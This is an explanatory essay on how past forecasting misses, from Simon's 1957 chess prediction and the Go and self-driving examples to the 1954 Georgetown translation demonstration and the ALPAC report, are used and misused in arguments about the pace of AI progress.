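# Past forecasting misses in arguments about the speed of AI progress

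## What a forecasting miss is and how it becomes an argument

A forecasting miss is a prediction that turned out wrong. In debates about artificial intelligence, people cite old misses as evidence about today's forecasts, especially forecasts of human-level AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Human-level AI can do all, or nearly all, the intellectual work people can do. A person's timeline is their forecast of when it will arrive. A remembered miss is a wrong forecast that people still cite in this way, and two of them are the standard examples.

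People who expect fast AI progress cite the board game Go. In January 2016, when DeepMind announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten a professional player, the Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (2016) quoted a researcher as saying that many experts "were not expecting AI to crack Go in the next decade". Ten years later, Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that AlphaGo had reached its milestone "a decade before many experts thought possible". The usual conclusion is that experts underestimate AI, and that human-level AI may therefore come sooner than experts expect.

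People who expect slow progress recall that companies promised self-driving cars by 2020. Lee (2025), in *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?*, compared the AI industry's mood to that of the self-driving industry in 2018. That May, Fiat Chrysler announced that Waymo, Google's self-driving company, would buy up to 62,000 of its minivans. Lee, a journalist covering the field, believed at the time that large-scale commercial use was close. People who cite this miss argue that insiders get carried away, so their timelines for human-level AI are probably too short.

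Both stories can be true, but the inference from an old error to a new forecast is doubtful. Its strength depends on what the old forecast was, how many other forecasts there were, and why people remember this one.

### What a forecast has to contain

Scoring a forecast requires an event, a date and a probability. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* reviewed past forecasting exercises and found that old forecasts often lack at least one of these. A 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 is easy to check, but a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 is hard to check because it didn't specify how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Forecasts without probabilities are just as hard to score, because a forecaster whose predictions come true half the time has done well if they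 claimed 50% confidence but poorly if they claimed 90%.

Some forecasters make their predictions easy to check. The roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to review them every New Year's Day for 32 years. In the third review, Brooks (2021) remarked that anyone can make predictions, but usually nobody holds the forecaster to the result. A forecast is resolved once its outcome is known. Scoring a set of forecasts before all of them could have resolved distorts the result, a problem statisticians call censoring.

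An AI forecast also needs to be clear about whether the event concerns capability or deployment. Capability is what a system can do in a test, such as a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks scored so that people can compare systems. Deployment is how widely people use the system in ordinary life. The Go forecast was about capability, because one program had to win one match. The self-driving promises were mostly about deployment, and the event was loosely defined, since "self-driving cars by 2020" could mean a taxi service in one suburb or a car on sale that drives anywhere. Neither slogan includes a probability. The two slogans are also compatible, because AI could reach capabilities sooner than experts expect and still spread more slowly than companies promise.

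A forecast is too fast if the forecaster overestimated progress, so that the event happened later than predicted or still has not happened. In a 1957 talk quoted in Muehlhauser's (2016) study of early AI predictions, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. A forecast is too slow if the forecaster underestimated progress and the event happened sooner than predicted, as with Go, which some experts had thought was a decade away.

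### How little one miss proves

A forecaster who gives an event a 10% chance expects such events to happen one time in ten. When one of them happens, the forecaster may not have made a mistake. Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they put at 10% happen about 10% of the time, the events they put at 70% happen about 70% of the time, and so on, which can only be judged across many forecasts.

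A forecast of "ten years off" is most naturally read as a median, the date that the forecaster thinks the event is equally likely to come before or after. (For a group, the median is the middle answer.) If the event arrives after one year, it is still a surprise, but how surprising it is depends on the chance the forecaster gave to the first year, which "ten years off" doesn't specify.

A single miss is some evidence of bias, but how much depends on how it was found. Suppose a critic suspects that when a certain group of experts gives an event a 10% chance, the true rate is 30%. The critic picks one such forecast at random, and the event happens. That was three times as likely if the suspicion is right, so the result favours the critic by three to one. Now suppose instead that the critic reads through twenty such forecasts on unrelated events, looking for one where the event happened, and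 reports that one. Well-calibrated experts would supply at least one with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Experts with the suspected bias would supply one with probability 1 − 0.7²⁰, or about 99.9%. The ratio is now only 1.14 to one, so the same miss is almost no evidence of bias.

Remembered misses resemble the second case far more than the first, because nobody draws them at random. Open Philanthropy noticed the same habit in arguments about long-range forecasting generally. Writers who think it feasible list a few old forecasts that look prescient, and writers who think it hopeless list a few that failed badly.

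### The outside view and the choice of a class

The appeal to past cases is based on a respectable method. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) argued that people tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. They take an inside view, forecasting from the plan and the details of the case at hand, and their forecasts are usually too optimistic. A forecaster taking the outside view sets those details aside and looks at how similar cases, called the reference class, turned out.

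The best-known illustration is one of Daniel Kahneman's own projects. In the 1970s Kahneman assembled a team to write a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year, each member wrote down how much longer the work would take, and the estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, about other teams that had started from scratch. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. Fox had known all this when he wrote down his own estimate a few minutes earlier, yet it was as hopeful as everyone else's. The team finished eight years later, and the education ministry never used the book.

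This story is itself a remembered miss. Kahneman writes in *Beware the 'inside view'* that the accuracy of the outside view in that one case "was surely a fluke" and is no evidence for the method. The argument for the outside view has to rest on general grounds, and Kahneman adds the condition that the forecaster has chosen the reference class properly.

That condition is hard to meet. Any event belongs to many classes, and different classes give different answers, which philosophers call the reference class problem. *The outside view* quotes at length a 2003 article by Lovallo and Kahneman, in which a manager plans a plant to make olefins, a group of basic industrial chemicals, using a new process. The obvious class is existing olefin plants, but a better one may be plants of any kind that used a new process, since the novelty may matter more than the product. Even good data don't settle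 the choice. The same chapter cites Bent Flyvbjerg's figures on large construction projects, where cost forecasts were typically off by 44% for rail, 33% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. Someone planning a tram line that runs along a street and over a new bridge could defend using any of these three classes.

The spread is much wider for human-level AI. A forecaster can class it with board games, with products that have to work safely in public, or with earlier forecasts of human-level AI. Muehlhauser had encountered the argument, based on those earlier forecasts, that AI has been over-hyped repeatedly and today's projections are therefore probably too optimistic as well. Choosing a narrower class doesn't settle the question, because board games alone include Simon's chess forecast, which was thirty years too optimistic, and the Go forecasts, which were about ten years too pessimistic.

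Once people agree on a reference class, they still have to decide how far to move a forecast towards its average. Lovallo and Kahneman say this depends on how reliable such forecasts have been. In their example, a studio executive expects a film to take $95 million, similar films took $40 million on average, and the correlation between forecasts and results is 0.6. The executive should add roughly 0.6 of the $55 million gap to the average and predict $73 million. (The article gets $62 million because it subtracts 0.6 of the gap from the executive's forecast. By that rule, a perfectly reliable forecaster would have to abandon the forecast and predict the average.) The adjustment needs an average and a correlation, and a famous example supplies neither. Arguing from such examples is nonetheless also called taking the "outside view". *Inside/Outside View*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong,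 notes that the term's meaning has expanded beyond reference classes.

People also tend to prefer the example even when they have the statistics. *The outside view* describes a 2004 experiment by Freymuth and Ronan, who asked participants to choose a treatment for an invented disease and gave them the success rates and a story about one patient. When a treatment that worked 90% of the time came with a story of failure, only 39% of participants chose it. When a treatment that worked 30% of the time came with a story of success, 78% did.

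### What people remember

Two memory effects determine which stories come to mind. The first is hindsight bias, the tendency to believe, after learning an outcome, that one had expected it. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, measured it by testing people's memories of their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked Israeli university students to estimate the probability of each of fifteen possible outcomes per visit, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Some time after the visits, they unexpectedly asked the students to recall their estimates, or to reconstruct any they had forgotten. The students then marked which events they thought had happened.

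About three quarters of the students generally recalled too high a probability for events that they believed had happened. The share was 67% when students recalled their forecasts two weeks later and 84% when they did so three to six months later. The line that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the median answers implies that a student who had given such an event a 20% probability would typically recall having given it about 61%. For events that students believed had not happened, 57% generally recalled too low a probability, a weak effect that is hard to tell from chance.

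The sample was small and the subject was diplomacy, but the pattern may carry over to AI. If it does, someone who watched AlphaGo win may well falsely remember half expecting it, while someone who believed in driverless cars by 2020 is more likely to remember that belief accurately. Fischhoff and Beyth also asked students who had never given probabilities what they would have said beforehand, and found much the same bias. Most people who now argue about AlphaGo's win also gave no probabilities beforehand, so their sense of how surprising it was is much weaker evidence than what people wrote before the match.

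The second effect is availability, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one of the ten studies in *Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973), participants listened to a list of 39 names, 19 of very famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. The very famous people included Richard Nixon and Elizabeth Taylor, and the less famous included William Fulbright and Lana Turner. Participants who tried to recall the names remembered on average 12.3 of the very famous ones and 8.4 of the others. Another 99 participants judged whether the list held more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly picked the sex with the very famous names.

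Some forecasts are much better known than others. Hassabis puts the audience for AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol at over 200 million. A forecast about a speech recogniser's error rate could miss by as many years as one about Go without anyone outside the field hearing of it.

Uneven recall can make unbiased forecasters look biased. Suppose they make 100 wrong forecasts, 50 too fast and 50 too slow. People remember 20% of the too-fast ones, perhaps because companies advertised them and newspapers later mocked them, but only 5% of the too-slow ones. They will then remember ten too-fast forecasts and two or three too-slow ones, and will conclude that forecasters overestimate progress about four times as often as they underestimate it. Uneven recall can also hide a real bias. If 20 forecasts were too fast and 80 too slow, people would remember four of each at the same recall rates, and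 forecasters who underestimated progress four times as often as they overestimated it would look balanced.

Nobody knows what share of AI forecasts people remember, and it surely differs between a laboratory that built a Go program and a newsroom that covered driverless cars. People mostly stop discussing forecasts that came true.

A remembered miss needs checking before it can support an argument. The first step is to establish who made the forecast and exactly what they predicted. The original wording matters because Muehlhauser, who traced many early AI predictions to their sources, found that later writers commonly exaggerate the hype in some of the best-known ones. The next step is to find out what other people said at the time, since the forecaster who gets quoted may have been an outlier. It also matters what happened afterward, and whether it happened in a test or in ordinary use.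 The last step is to identify what people now use the case to prove and whether it proves that.

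## The early promises of human-level AI, 1957 to 1973

People who doubt short timelines often say that human-level AI is always twenty years away. The saying draws on forecasts from the late 1950s and the 1960s, when several founders of the field expected machines to match the human mind within a few decades. Every date they gave has passed. But some of the best-known quotations are less reliable than they look, and many of the founders' colleagues expected much slower progress.

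### What the founders forecast

Simon's chess forecast was one of four he made on 14 November 1957, at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had prepared the talk with Allen Newell, another AI pioneer, and it was published as Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). The other three forecasts were that, also within ten years, a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, a computer would write music that critics took seriously, and most theories in psychology would be computer programs or qualitative statements about them. He added that the range of problems machines could handle would match that of the human mind "in a visible future", but gave no date.

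Simon based his forecasts on a handful of working programs, which he described in passages quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). One, which he wrote with Newell and their colleague J. C. Shaw, proved mathematical theorems. Another played a fair game of checkers, and a computer at the University of Illinois composed music in the manner of Palestrina. Simon warned his audience that such successes were "still very few".

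The mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good was more explicit about dates, and Muehlhauser collected four of his forecasts. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. He assumed that someone would build one within a century, which he thought likely. In 1962 he gave 1978 as the year when machines would take over the hardest problems of science. In 1965 he thought it more likely than not that an "ultraintelligent machine", far better than any person at every intellectual activity, would exist before 2000. By 1970 his date for that machine was 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than the date he had given in 1962 for roughly the same event.

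Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, was vaguer. In 1961, aged 33, he said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within his lifetime, a forecast that is hard to call wrong because it says "may". In 1967 he wrote more boldly that people would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence "within a generation". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, his deadline fell between 1992 and 1997.

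### Chess, and a bet against it

Chess is the easiest of Simon's four forecasts to score because a match has a winner, while people can argue about which theorems are important and which critics count. The chess forecast came true thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, the early researchers believed that understanding the essence of great chess playing would mean understanding the core of human intellect. But Deep Blue won at chess without anything like general intelligence. The optimists were wrong about both when the milestone would arrive and what it would mean, and anyone who uses a milestone to predict when human-level AI will arrive can make either mistake.

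One sceptic was David Levy, then the Scottish chess champion, who attended an AI conference in Edinburgh in August 1968. *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) recounts how he beat John McCarthy, a leading AI professor at Stanford, in a friendly game at a cocktail party, and McCarthy remarked that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. Levy offered to bet £500 that McCarthy was wrong, and their host, the AI researcher Donald Michie, took half of McCarthy's side of the bet.

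McCarthy was claiming much less than Simon had. Levy was a strong player but a long way below the world champion, and the programs had until 1978, eleven years longer than Simon had given them. They still fell short. In 1978 Levy beat the program CHESS 4.7, running on a mainframe, at an exhibition in Toronto, according to Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*. He then won a second bet covering a further five years. By his own account, in HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play*, he went on to publish an article naming 1997 as the first year in which a program would win a match against a reigning world champion, which was exactly right. (He was less lucky with Go, where he expected a program to reach world champion level in about 2035.)

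By the 1980s some experts had become too pessimistic. The Computer History Museum's *Endgame* recounts that a panel at a 1984 computing conference could not agree on whether a computer would ever defeat the best human chess player. Deep Blue did so thirteen years later. People can therefore cite chess as evidence that experts overestimate progress, using the 1957 forecast, or that they underestimate it, using the doubts of 1984.

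### Quotations that changed in the retelling

In his most quoted line, Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser notes that the line comes from a passage about comparative advantage, the economic principle that each party should do the work in which its advantage is greatest or its disadvantage smallest. Simon expected people to still have many jobs in 1980, such as operating earth-moving equipment, solving some unusual problems and serving customers face to face. Muehlhauser concludes that it isn't clear Simon was forecasting anything like human-level AI.

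That reading may be too generous. Because of comparative advantage, people could keep those jobs even if machines could do every job better. Simon drew this distinction himself, writing that machines would have the ability "technologically" while people kept an advantage "economically". The context shows that he did not foresee mass unemployment by 1980, but it does much less to soften his claim about capability, which was badly wrong.

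A quotation attributed to Minsky has a worse problem, because he may never have said it. In November 1970 *Life* magazine published *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a profile of Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. The profile quoted Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being", and that a few months later the machine would be at genius level.

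Minsky denied making the forecast. Two histories of AI report that he objected in writing, and one says he did so when he saw the article in print. That timing supports his denial, because in 1970 the forecast could not yet have failed, so he wasn't just distancing himself from a failed prediction. Darrach was also an unreliable reporter. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with him for the article, said that Darrach described demonstrations that never took place and that many of his direct quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach misspelled Shakey's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that the robot could roam the moon for months with the right equipment, when it could barely manage a straight corridor.

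The evidence on the other side is weaker, though not negligible. Muehlhauser did not find a copy of Minsky's rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky said that Darrach had made the quotation up, and that at the time he had shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. But the earliest source Muehlhauser could find for Minsky endorsing that estimate is from 1981, and the earliest for McCarthy saying something similar is from 1977. Minsky may have misremembered his 1970 view as the more cautious one he held later, much as the students in Fischhoff and Beyth's study misremembered their own forecasts. Minsky also expected in 1967 to see the problem largely solved within a generation, so he might well have said something rash to a journalist three years later.

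On balance, the *Life* quotation is too doubtful to count as Minsky's forecast, and his 1967 statement is a better guide to what he thought. People still use it, however. The *Marvin Minsky* entry in Boys Who Cried AI, an online archive of failed AI forecasts, lists the quotation as his prediction for 1978 and leaves out the denial.

Sceptics' recollections can also be wrong. Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* reproduces the recollections of a chess expert who says he laughed at Simon's forecast because he "knew too much about chess". He dates the talk to 1956 and calls it a presidential inaugural address, but it was a banquet address in 1957. These mistakes are trivial, but the laughter is also a memory written down afterwards, and hindsight could have exaggerated it.

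### What their colleagues expected

Some researchers were less optimistic than Simon, Good and Minsky. At a panel discussion in 1961, John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, gave a cautious lecture on what computers could do. McCarthy told him that his general picture was almost completely false, and Minsky offered bets on what existing machines would eventually achieve. Pierce replied, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, told the same panel that pattern recognition and translation might need a different kind of computer from any that existed. Two years later he wrote that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came.

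Muehlhauser notes that the vast majority of early AI publications contain nothing about how fast the field would progress, and that doubters may have had less reason than enthusiasts to write about it. We therefore can't tell from the few bold forecasts what a typical researcher believed.

*Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Asked when a computer system would show adult human intelligence, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said in more than 50 years. (The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) *Michie and overoptimism*, by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, points out that 63 people answered this question, while the main collection of published forecasts has only eleven others from before 1980. It argues that if the poll and those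 forecasts disagree, the famous forecasters are the outliers.

The poll is a limited guide to the whole period. By 1972 the field had been through some setbacks, including a damning 1966 report on machine translation, so the same people might have answered more hopefully in 1960. Nobody seems to have asked them how confident they were, and AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Michie wrote almost nothing about how the poll was done. He warned that forecasts of machine intelligence had no objective basis. *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) introduced its own consultation of AI experts just as soberly, describing machines as "still remote" from the complexity of human thought.

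The computer scientists polled in 1972 were still too optimistic as a group. Their median estimate for human-level AI was fifty years, and nearly six in ten expected it by 2022, but it had not arrived by then. The poll supports the claim that most people in the field underestimated how long the work would take, though it undercuts the stronger claim that everyone in early AI expected success within twenty years.

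### Is it always twenty years away?

The saying can be tested against a large collection of forecasts. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses a database that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter compiled for the Singularity Institute, an AI safety organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Wang and Potter searched the literature from 1950 onwards and found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI.

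Armstrong reduced each of the 95 forecasts to a single year. He used the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, and the stated year if they gave one with a 50% probability. Many statements required a judgement call. "Within thirty years" can mean a range that starts now or a date thirty years off, and the two readings put the forecast fifteen years apart. A forecast of "within forty years" could therefore enter the database as a forecast of AI in twenty years.

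About a third of the predictions placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years in the future. Armstrong and Sotala found that this range was also the most common among 15 forecasts that had already failed. They also tested a rival theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, and found little evidence for it. Of 55 predictions where they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 gave a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

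Their most striking result, that experts and lay people gave almost identical answers, came from a spreadsheet error. Armstrong and Sotala had found 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 non-expert ones in the 16-to-25-year window, and took this as a strong hint that expertise added nothing. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column recording who was an expert. The column they had used recorded how each person had reached the prediction, and "expert authority" was one of the options. The comparison therefore counted Good, Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil as both experts and non-experts, and Darrach, the *Life* journalist, as an expert. Sotala (2016) confirmed the mistake in a post with the same title.

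Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by what they did for a living, and the groups no longer looked alike:

| Forecasters | Predicted AI 10 to 25 years ahead | Predicted AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All together | 36% | 22% |

The groups are small, so the exact percentages mean little. Armstrong still saw a preference for 10 to 25 years in every group except the last. But the gap between the two kinds of researcher suggests that people who think AGI is near are more likely to choose to work on it.

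Correcting the error does not fix the way the predictions were collected. AI Impacts cleaned the data by removing duplicates, survey summaries and repeated forecasts by the same person, and adding a few missing predictions, which left 65. Muehlhauser classified 46 of these as coming from three groups: 5 from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. One of the futurists had co-founded the institute that paid for the search, and most of the interviews appeared on a website the institute had created. Searchers with different connections might have found quite different forecasts, and Muehlhauser came across several that the collection lacked.

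People who volunteer a forecast in public may also differ from people who answer a survey. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* compares the two and finds that surveys tend to give dates roughly a decade later. The matching was rough, and of seven surveys, three gave medians 7, 11 and 23 years later than public statements by similar people, three fell within the expected range, and one was two years earlier. But it makes sense that surveys would give later dates, because someone who thinks AI is a century away has little reason to announce it.

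The evidence for the word "always" is the weakest. Muehlhauser reports that the collection contains only three individual forecasts published between 1971 and 1992, two of them by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Few experts in those years discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, and the boom of the early 1980s was mainly about narrow commercial programs. Most of the forecasts in the collection were made within twenty years of one another, so they cannot establish a habit lasting half a century. They do support the narrower claim that the field's founders were more optimistic than later forecasters. AI Impacts found that all six of the very early predictions it looked at put human-level AI less than 30 years away, and 30 years was the median wait in the data. If early forecasters had been no more optimistic than later ones, that would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time.

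### Hubert Dreyfus, right and wrong

The best-known critic of the early forecasts was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who in 1965 wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Dreyfus saw early successes in AI research lead repeatedly to grand claims, then to unexpected difficulties and disappointment. He thought the difficulties came from the programs' reliance on explicit rules, whereas people use context to resolve ambiguous sentences and recognise objects through processes they are not aware of. He expected the optimism to fade and good chess programs to remain a long way off.

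Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, judged much of Dreyfus's report astonishingly prescient, and right for the right reasons. Muehlhauser had expected to side with the report's detractors, but came to the same view after reading it. The field mostly ignored the report at the time. One of the few replies was Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies* (1968).

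But Dreyfus also went too far. He suggested that computers might be close to the limit of their abilities and that nothing researchers could do would lead directly to intelligent machines. Such machines, he thought, would eventually require something other than digital computers. Armstrong and colleagues count this against him, because by 2014 digital computers could beat everyone at chess, produce understandable translations of most texts, and win at the quiz game *Jeopardy!*, with its wordplay and ambiguous clues.

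Sceptics can therefore cite Dreyfus as an outsider who saw through the hype, and optimists can cite him as a critic who declared limits that computers later passed. Which use is fair depends partly on what he meant by "digital computer". Muehlhauser points out that Dreyfus often wrote that digital computers could not do something when he meant computers programmed with the methods of the 1960s. On that reading, later successes with other methods don't refute him, but his argument offers little guidance on how soon better methods would come.

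It would have been hard to know in 1965 that Dreyfus deserved a hearing. He had no background in computing and was contradicting the people who had built the field. Muehlhauser guesses that with more than forty hours of study he would have agreed more with Shannon and Pierce than with Simon and Minsky, but says he can't be sure, since he read Dreyfus knowing how the next fifty years went.

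## Machine translation

Forecasters have been both far too optimistic and far too pessimistic about machine translation. The organisers of a 1954 demonstration expected practical systems within three to five years. In 1960 one of the field's pioneers argued that no machine would ever translate as well as a qualified person, but by 2025 machines were outscoring human translators in tests on several language pairs.

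### The 1954 demonstration

On 7 January 1954, an IBM 701 computer at IBM's New York headquarters translated Russian sentences into English. An operator who knew no Russian punched the sentences onto cards, and the computer printed the translations. IBM worked with Léon Dostert, a linguist at Georgetown University, on the project, and the *New York Times* reported it on its front page.

*The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) describes a program with only six rules and a vocabulary of 250 items, counting word stems and endings separately. Each Russian entry had at most two English equivalents, plus code numbers for choosing between them. For instance, the stem *ugl-* could mean "coal" or "angle", so its code made the program check the ending, where *-ya* gave "coal" and *-a* gave "angle". Another rule swapped neighbouring words, so that *gyeneral mayor*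 came out as "major general".

Dostert and his colleague Paul Garvin chose sentences that these rules could handle. Most of the sixty or so were about organic chemistry, such as "Starch is produced by mechanical methods from potatoes". None was a question, contained a negative or joined two clauses. Russian has no articles, so a translation program normally has to work out where English needs "the" or "a". Garvin largely avoided this problem by picking sentences whose English translations needed few articles. The newspapers preferred the few sentences on general topics, such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech". These were the least representative because the team had written dictionary entries and codes specifically for them.

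In IBM's press release, Dostert predicted that "five, perhaps three years hence", electronic translation "in important functional areas of several languages may well be an accomplished fact". *Electronic Translation* (1954), in the Journal of the Franklin Institute, followed the release closely. Cuthbert Hurd of IBM told reporters that the company would design a special translating machine. According to a press report reprinted by Hutchins (1994), it was to be ready in three to five years, when the Georgetown scholars expected to finish their side of the work. Dostert also estimated that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words.

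Some of the hype did not come from the researchers. The *New York Herald Tribune* reported that the machine would eventually understand a sentence about taxiing a plane on an apron and translate both ambiguous words correctly. No other newspaper carried this prediction, and Hutchins, in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, suspects that the reporter made it up. Dostert said that nobody could yet put in a Russian book and get out an English one. He called the experiment a "Kitty Hawk", after the place where the Wright brothers first flew.

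Other researchers disliked seeing research announced through newspapers, and suspected that the computer had stored some of the sentences whole. But Dostert also wanted to attract money, and in 1956, after Soviet researchers had taken up the subject, Georgetown received a large grant that secretly came from the CIA. The new project's staff studied the 1954 method for a few months and then abandoned it.

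### The box in the pen

The best-known sceptic was the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had been the field's first paid researcher. MIT hired him in 1951 to survey the prospects for machine translation, and he later wrote that in June 1952 he was probably the only person spending more than half his time on it. He estimated that by the end of 1958 the field had 200 to 250 full-time workers and was spending $3 million a year. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960), he wrote that early progress had convinced many researchers that a working system was close, but that the many problems they had solved were only the simplest ones.

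Bar-Hillel's main argument is in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960). In his example, Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. Readers immediately choose the playpen because they know that a toy box fits inside a playpen and not inside a writing pen. No dictionary or grammar contains that fact. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to make the right choice, except by a trick that would fail on the next example.

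Bar-Hillel did not think that a computer could settle the meaning of an ambiguous word by reading more of the surrounding text. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had prompted much of the research, had suggested that it could, given enough words on either side. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for intelligent readers, who already know a great deal about the world, and that Weaver had wrongly assumed it would work for computers too.

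Colleagues usually asked Bar-Hillel why someone couldn't give the machine the knowledge it lacked. He answered that it would need a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". People know an unlimited number of facts because they can infer new ones. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five and fewer than nine, without having memorised either fact. Nobody had seriously proposed a way to make a machine draw such inferences when a person would.

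Bar-Hillel admitted that he had no idea how often such sentences occur and that a whole scientific article might contain none. But if they occurred at all, a human editor would have to check the output. He also warned against extrapolating from early success. If the words of a 20-word sentence have two possible translations each on average, there are tens of thousands of combinations. A program might reduce these to about eighty, but the remaining choices are the hardest, and he expected a few per cent to stay unresolved despite every conceivable effort.

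The example makes a good case that high-quality translation requires knowledge of the world. It is much weaker evidence that machines could never do it, because that conclusion relies on nobody having yet found a way to supply the knowledge. In the main survey, Bar-Hillel wrote that machines unable to learn, "in a sophisticated sense of this word", would never consistently produce high-quality translations. This leaves open whether machines that can learn might do so, but he did not develop the thought. Bar-Hillel (1962) was again categorical that the quality of fully automatic translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators", even for scientific material.

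Claude Shannon saw the same difficulty but did not think it was impossible to overcome. In a 1963 article that Muehlhauser quotes, he called the results so far mediocre, though perhaps good enough for a reader to get the general idea. He thought computers would need "some primitive notion, at least, of the meaning" of the text to produce first-rate translations. He called that step "a rather formidable one" that "may take some time and significant innovation". Shannon's judgement has held up better than Dostert's or Bar-Hillel's, but nobody can score it as a forecast because he gave no date.

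### What the ALPAC committee found

In October 1963 the American agencies paying for the research asked for an independent review. The following April the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC. Its chair was John Pierce, the Bell Labs research director who had argued with McCarthy and Minsky in 1961. Two of its members had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with it. One of them, Oettinger, had already endorsed the main points of Bar-Hillel's critique (Oettinger 1963).

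ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) drew on a study by the American Institutes for Research, which gave readers the same Russian documents in three forms: a human translation, the raw output of the US Air Force's translation system, and that output after a human editor had corrected it. Readers of the machine versions did worse than readers of the human translation on every measure:

| Text | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
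|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw output | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, edited output | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, raw output | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, edited output | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

Editing also removed most of the savings. The Air Force paid $36 per thousand Russian words for edited machine translation, compared with $40 for its own translators and $33 for outside contractors. A government translation service charged $16 per thousand English words for work that experts judged better. There was no shortage of translators either. About 500 were looking for work through the Washington employment office, which had no full-time vacancies for them.

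The committee concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It thought a sudden breakthrough very unlikely, but it did not say that machine translation was impossible. It printed a letter from Victor Yngve, the head of MIT's project, who was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical. Yngve said it was "anybody's guess" how soon. The committee recommended funding computational linguistics as a science, along with practical ways to make human translators faster and cheaper.

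The committee's case was partly unfair. It printed output from four recent systems, one of which had turned guinea pigs into "maritime piglets", and remarked that the sentences from the 1954 Georgetown demonstration were more readable. Hutchins (1996) objects in *ALPAC* that the 1954 program only had to translate sentences its makers had chosen, while the later systems had to deal with unprepared text. The demonstration therefore raised false hopes in 1954 and made later work look like a step backwards in 1966.

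Accounts of the report's effect often exaggerate it. An AI textbook that Muehlhauser quotes says that the government cancelled all funding for translation projects. Hutchins agrees that the report ended substantial American funding for some twenty years, but notes that the projects at Harvard, Michigan and the University of Washington had finished before it came out, and that Georgetown's funding had stopped in 1963. Work continued at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. Hutchins also thinks the committee's much-repeated figure of $20 million spent on machine translation was too high and that $12–13 million is closer.

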